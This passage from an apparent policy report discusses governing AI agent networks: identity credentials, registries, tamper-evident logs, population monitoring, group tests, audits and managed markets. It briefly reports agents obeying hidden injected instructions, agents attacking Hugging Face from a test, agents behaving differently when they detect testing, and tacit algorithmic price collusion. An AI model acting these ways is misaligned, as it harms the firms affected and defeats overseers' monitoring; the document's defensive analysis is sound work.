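NIST published ten principles on 27 October after receiving more than 600 responses, and Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Agents should have minimal, temporary and revocable access, and should leave records they can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle, and plans demonstrations in business and consumer settings.

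NIST received over 80 substantive comments in a separate consultation on agent security. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) summarise them in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, written for the Technology Policy Institute, a US think tank. Companies such as Okta and Twilio want agents to have verifiable credentials that an issuer can revoke at machine speed. Most respondents want NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of creating a new one. Several respondents are promoting their own identity systems as the foundation, so they stand to benefit from the identifiers they support.

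The best evidence that identifiers can work comes from payments. Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026. According to Reid and colleagues, it lets some bank customers authorise an agent to make purchases, and the merchant and the banks can see that an agent made the payment. But a card network already has members, contracts and a central organisation that its members all trust.

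Revocation is the weakest part of the design. An issuer has no reliable way to warn everyone who might accept a stolen credential, so designers make credentials expire quickly. If a credential lasts 24 hours and the thief can't renew it, the thief has at most a day to use it. An outbreak that doubles every half hour would double 48 times in a day, but only twice in the life of a one-hour credential. But a million agents with one-hour credentials would send the issuer about 280 renewal requests a second, and an hour's outage at the issuer would stop them all.

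An identifier also does not show whether an agent is behaving well. The purchasing agent that obeyed a hidden instruction and deleted the freight company's bookings could have had a valid identifier.

### Registries of agents and services

A registry is a searchable list of agents or of the tools they use. An operator submits an entry with the agent's identifier, purpose and emergency contact. The registry's administrator checks the entry, other agents look it up before a deal, and the administrator withdraws it if something goes wrong. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) treats registration and the vetting of shared resources as two of the four foundations of a safe open network, alongside standard protocols and governance.

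Registries are most useful against failures that spread through shared software. Reid and colleagues suggest that publishers sign each release of a tool and that agents check the signature before using it. If a release proved harmful, the registry would withdraw it and alert the agents that use it. The signature check would stop an outsider from swapping in a poisoned version of the tool, but not an attacker who had taken over the publisher's account, because the poisoned update would then have a genuine signature.

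Companies, universities or volunteers can run registries, and some already do. Agents in the AI Village have listed themselves on public registries, and MIT's Project NANDA is building one that many institutions would run jointly. ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw add-ons, grew faster than its vetting. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) reports an attack there that involved 1,184 malicious add-ons. ClawHub had published about 10,700 add-ons in total by March 2026. AI may also have written the listed tools. Research from the UK AI Security Institute found signs of AI authorship in 6% of tool servers in early 2025 and 62% a year later.

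Project NANDA also plans to give agents reputation scores for accuracy, timeliness and incidents. Such scores depend on honest reports from other agents. Reid and colleagues point out that Sybil attacks can inflate the scores, and that language models tend to give praise too much weight when they summarise an agent's reputation. They know of no working reputation system that solves both problems.

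### One purchase, with and without records

In the server purchase, a manager cut the agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during the negotiation. Suppose this happened on the second of three days, and the agent then ordered servers for $18,000. The buyer refuses to pay and says it never approved the order. An investigator has to consider four explanations:

- an impostor used the buyer's name;
- a thief used the buyer's credential;
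- the buyer's agent relied on the old limit;
- one of the firms changed its records afterwards.

Without identifiers, a registry or shared logs, the investigator has only the two firms' private logs. The supplier's log contains an order from an agent that gave the buyer's name, and the buyer's log contains a negotiation with an agent that gave the supplier's name. Either firm could have edited its log, so the investigator can't rule out any of the four explanations.

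If both agents have identifiers, the order is signed with the buyer's key. An impostor who had only the buyer's name could not have signed it, but someone who had stolen the key could have. The credential also lists the $20,000 limit and the date of issue. If the buyer had renewed the credential every day, the third day's credential would have listed a limit of $10,000, and the supplier's agent could have refused the order.

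A registry adds the history of each credential and a list of the software each agent uses. The investigator can check whether the buyer revoked the credential before the order. If a malicious add-on stole the credential, the investigator can also warn other firms that listed the same add-on.

With shared logs, each firm signs its own entries. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an old entry would break every fingerprint after it. The firms regularly send their latest fingerprint to the marketplace, which prevents either from secretly rewriting its whole log. The investigator can now combine the two logs and see that the agent checked its limit only on the first day, which strongly supports the third explanation.

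| Question | Private logs only | With identifiers | With a registry as well | With shared logs as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who placed the order? | Someone using the buyer's name | Someone holding the buyer's key | Also whether the buyer had revoked the key | Also whether the buyer's own agent sent the order |
| What was the limit? | The buyer's word | $20,000 when the buyer issued the credential | Any replacement credential | Lowered on day two, but the agent didn't check again |
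| Did a firm change its records? | Unknown | Signed messages are safe | Registry entries are safe too | Later changes would show |
| Who else is at risk? | Unknown | Unknown | Firms using the same add-on | Firms whose logs contain the same harmful instruction |

Browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to catch wrongly issued website certificates. But a firm can sign a false entry. As Reid and colleagues note, a signature commits the firm to its record without proving that the action happened. A hidden instruction would also be absent from the logs unless they included everything the agent had read.

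### Monitoring whole populations

Some failures are visible only in data from many operators. To find them, a monitor collects basic facts about each interaction, such as which agents took part, what tool they used and what price they agreed on. It then looks for patterns, for instance prices that move together or the same text appearing at many companies. Its alerts can go to a person or trigger an automatic halt.

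Monitoring helps most with feedback loops, collusion and instructions that spread between agents. A marketplace can monitor its own members, but an open network has no central company to do so. A task group in NIST's industry consortium is working on agent monitoring and containment, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

Population data can reveal problems that agents' messages don't, as in the earlier example of Germany's fuel market, where prices rose without an agreement. Reid and colleagues report that margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after sellers adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had no way to exchange messages, so there were no communications to monitor. On Moltbook, 10a Labs found two coordinated campaigns by analysing posts from the whole site. Both studies used past data, so they don't show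 that monitoring could have caught either problem in time.

When only some agents report to a monitor, it receives reports from both sides of an even smaller share of interactions. Suppose 60% of agents report and agents interact at random. The monitor then receives reports from both sides of 36% of interactions (0.6 × 0.6), from one side of 48%, and from neither side of 16%. If an instruction passes through five agents, the chance that all five report is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Criminals would also avoid reporting, so the missing agents would include many of the most dangerous ones.

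Monitors can also misread what they see. If sellers all raise their prices, they may be colluding, or their costs may have gone up. And even agents that aren't trying to hide anything may develop compressed ways of communicating that people can't read.

### Testing agents in groups

Agents that pass tests individually can still fail when they interact. In a group test, several organisations put their agents into a closed copy of the environment where they will work. The organiser gives the agents conflicting goals, adds some hostile agents, and lets them interact for a long time. All the organisations see the results, fix their agents and repeat the test.

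A marketplace could make such tests a condition of membership, and a public institute could run them for a whole industry. Reid and colleagues say that several groups are already developing suitable environments. In the meantime, a company can test with imitations of other firms' agents, but the test's usefulness depends on how accurately the company guesses those agents' behavior.

Simulations have exposed failures that tests of individual agents would miss. In GovSim, groups of language models share a resource such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, they quickly used it up in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available. In another experiment, adding one persuasive hostile agent to a group debate lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

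No test can cover every combination of agents. Fifty kinds of agent form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Even after 300 independent tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. In a marketplace with 10,000 deals a day, a rate near that limit could still mean about 100 failures a day.

Test results go out of date as the network changes. A booking agent may do well against a handful of competitors and badly six months later against dozens. Agents may also behave differently when they detect a test. Testers can check for this by telling an agent in some runs that nobody is monitoring it, then comparing its behaviour across runs.

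Group tests of capable agents can be dangerous. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test whose 1,200 agents were supposed to have no contact with each other. A test that deliberately connects agents needs even stronger barriers between the agents and the internet.

### Outside audit and the White House Accord

Developers currently decide for themselves whether their controls are good enough. An outside auditor would choose a sample of records, test the controls, question the staff and report any weaknesses. The US guidance of October 2026 lists using independent external auditors as one way to prepare for an incident, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

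METR's investigation at OpenAI is the best evidence of what outsiders can contribute. It better explained why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI limited the investigation's scope, and the investigators arrived more than two weeks after the attack ended.

Embedded evaluators would work continuously inside a developer instead of arriving after an incident. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his company to it. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Such an evaluator at OpenAI might have objected in June when staff let a test continue after an alert. But evaluators who spend months with a company may come to share its outlook, and the company can end a voluntary arrangement if it finds them inconvenient.

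On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", although it is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

The accord is a useful public commitment from companies that had serious problems over the summer. Its value depends on who chooses the auditors, which records they can see and whether they can publish what they find. A company that broke its promise would face embarrassment but no legal penalty. The accord also doesn't bind the many other companies that run agents, or the volunteers who run tool servers.

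Financial auditing has had similar problems because companies pay their own auditors. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, the US Congress created a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies. AI auditors may need supervision of this kind. They would also need permission to compare findings, because an auditor working at one developer can't follow a failure that passes through agents running on another developer's models.

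### Sixteen institutions for agent networks

Ruan argues that open agent networks need a full set of institutions as well as better security. He takes his list from the American sociologist Talcott Parsons, who held that every lasting society must perform four functions. It must obtain resources, pursue shared goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. Ruan divides each function into four, which gives sixteen institutions:

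| Function | Institutions |
|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Investment; production; entrepreneurship; economic commitments |
| Pursuing goals | Administration; executive; legislature; legitimate authority |
| Holding members together | Allocation of interests; citizenship and enforcement; courts; shared norms |
| Preserving values | Education and culture; kinship and socialisation; moral community; ultimate values |

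He then splits each institution into four smaller functions and asks whether OpenClaw and the services around it perform them. By his count, they perform at most 12 of the 64 functions (19%). Under different scoring assumptions, the share ranges from 17% to 30%. Ruan finds technical infrastructure but almost no active governance, and no coordination between the institutions. He also argues that five leading governance frameworks, including the EU AI Act, would leave gaps even if everyone followed all of them.

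The list is a helpful reminder that a rule is of little use without someone to enforce it and someone to hear appeals. The score is less useful because it weights every function equally. A lack of courts is a serious problem when two firms dispute an order, but it's hard to see what damage a lack of kinship among agents would do. Ruan presents the list as a design specification and does not predict that agents will obey the institutions.

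Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, goes into more detail about separating powers. At present, one agent may plan a task, carry it out and judge the result. Ruan would divide these jobs among three independent branches:

1. **Legislation** sets the task and its limits in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain.
2. **Execution** carries out the task inside protected hardware.
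3. **Adjudication** checks the result before anyone releases it or takes an irreversible step.

In the server purchase, a separate checker could have stopped the $18,000 order if it had known about the new limit. But Ruan wants the contracts to be immutable, so the manager would presumably have needed a new contract to correct the limit. The three branches could also share a flaw if they ran on the same model.

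Nobody has shown that the design works in practice. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and it illustrates the system with a hypothetical case study of cross-border financial settlement. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, and his design relies on a digital token called NETX, so he may have a commercial interest in the approach.

### Managed agent markets

Other researchers want to govern agents through the markets in which they trade. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes "sandbox economies", which are partly separated from the human economy and in which agents trade with one another. A crash among agents can affect people more easily when the boundary between the two economies is more permeable. Whoever runs a sandbox economy could use auctions to share out scarce resources, or reward agents for working towards a common goal.

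A later paper from the same group, *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), applies the idea to a different danger. It argues that many specialised agents could together acquire abilities that none of them has alone. Testing each agent separately would not reveal these abilities, so the paper proposes managed markets with audits, reputation systems and human oversight. Reid and colleagues add that the market could put a price or quota on shared resources, and that its operator could map which agents influence which others.

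Exchanges already run auctions and card networks already process agents' payments, but no one has combined these parts into a managed agent economy at scale. The boundary of such an economy is also a weak point. Zenity Labs demonstrated that an attacker can use prompt injection to make an agent open an outside connection, where the market's rules don't apply.

Somebody also has to decide which agents may operate. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose letting the people affected by an agent decide with contributions of a special currency. Each side's support is

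S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

where each c is one person's contribution. Five supporters who give 4 units each have S = (5 × 2)² = 100. One opponent who gives 36 units has S = 36. The agent may run although the opponent contributed more in total, because the formula favours the number of people over their wealth. The agent's hardware would then receive a licence for a limited amount of computing.

The formula fails if people can use false identities. If the opponent split the 36 units among nine invented people, S would rise to (9 × 2)² = 324 and the agent would have to stop. Chandra and colleagues assume someone else has already solved this problem. Their proposal is a mathematical model for governing a single agent, and it excludes catastrophic and irreversible harm.

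### Privacy

Shared logs could reveal which suppliers a company uses and what it pays them. Records from a personal assistant could reveal its owner's illnesses, debts and political views.

Careful design can limit how much privacy is lost to monitoring. Each firm can keep its own log, share only fingerprints of its entries, and open particular entries if there is a dispute. Cryptography can also let an agent prove that it has enough money without revealing its balance. But fingerprints alone don't let a monitor see patterns across a population of agents, so better monitoring will always reduce privacy somewhat.

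Rules could also require identifiers only when an agent can do real damage to others, such as by spending money or changing someone else's system. People could still use agents to read public web pages and search anonymously.

### Power over the registry

Whoever runs a dominant registry could exclude a competitor's agents, charge high fees or study rivals' business. A government could order the operator to remove the government's critics. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that an identity standard could become a barrier to entry, and that the company whose design NIST chose would gain a lasting advantage. They are less worried about companies capturing the standard-setting process, because no single firm currently dominates the market.

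Several competing issuers under one standard would spread this power, as they do for website certificates. But a failure at one issuer can affect everyone. In 2011, hackers broke into the Dutch certificate issuer DigiNotar and created false certificates for Google and other sites. Someone used them to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

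A few well-supervised issuers of identifiers are probably safer than one or hundreds. They should be independent of the large developers and marketplaces, and if an issuer revokes an operator's identifier, the operator should be able to appeal quickly.

### Agents that never register

Anyone can run an open-source agent on a downloaded model, and no one can force them to register it. Criminals won't register their agents, and many honest hobbyists won't either unless registration is free and easy.

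A registry can be useful even if some agents are not registered, because other parties can limit what unregistered agents may do. A supplier could let any agent read its catalogue but require a registered identifier for orders on credit. An unregistered agent could pay in advance or leave a deposit. These limits would give honest operators a reason to register.

These limits protect only against agents that ask for access. The adaptive worm that Guan and colleagues built breaks in, so it doesn't need an account. A registered agent can also read a malicious instruction that an unregistered one has posted. Identifiers and registries would therefore reduce fraud more than break-ins or prompt injection.

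### Whether it is cheaper to build early

Reid and colleagues say that core infrastructure, shared halts and population monitoring are "cheaper to assemble" while open networks are forming, and may be expensive or impossible to add later. Ruan also says that institutions are easier to design before habits are established. Wibowo and Polyzos point out that the original internet lacked built-in security. The argument for acting early is plausible because later changes would affect more agents and more companies that profit from existing arrangements, but none of these works estimates the costs.

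Let's Encrypt, the favourite precedent of Reid and colleagues, counts partly against their argument. It began issuing free website certificates in 2015, about twenty years after encrypted web connections appeared. Fewer than half of page loads were encrypted in 2015, and around 80% were by early 2020. Retrofitting encryption was slow to start, but it proved feasible because the certificates were free and automatic and browser makers put pressure on unencrypted sites.

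Building early also risks building the wrong thing. Suppose the infrastructure costs E today and L later, and there is a probability p that today's design turns out to be useless and someone has to start again. Building early is cheaper on average if

E + pL < L, or p < 1 − E/L

If waiting makes the work five times as expensive, building oversight early is cheaper unless the early version has more than an 80% chance of failing. If waiting adds only half to the cost, that threshold falls to about 33%. The calculation leaves out the harm that agents do in the meantime, which favours building early, and the chance that large open networks never develop, which favours waiting.

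The claim is therefore most convincing for simple parts that almost any later system would need, such as identifiers, emergency contacts and tamper-evident logs. It is weaker for reputation scores, managed markets and sixteen new institutions, because nobody yet knows which versions would work. Logs are the most urgent, because a company can't recreate the ones it never kept.
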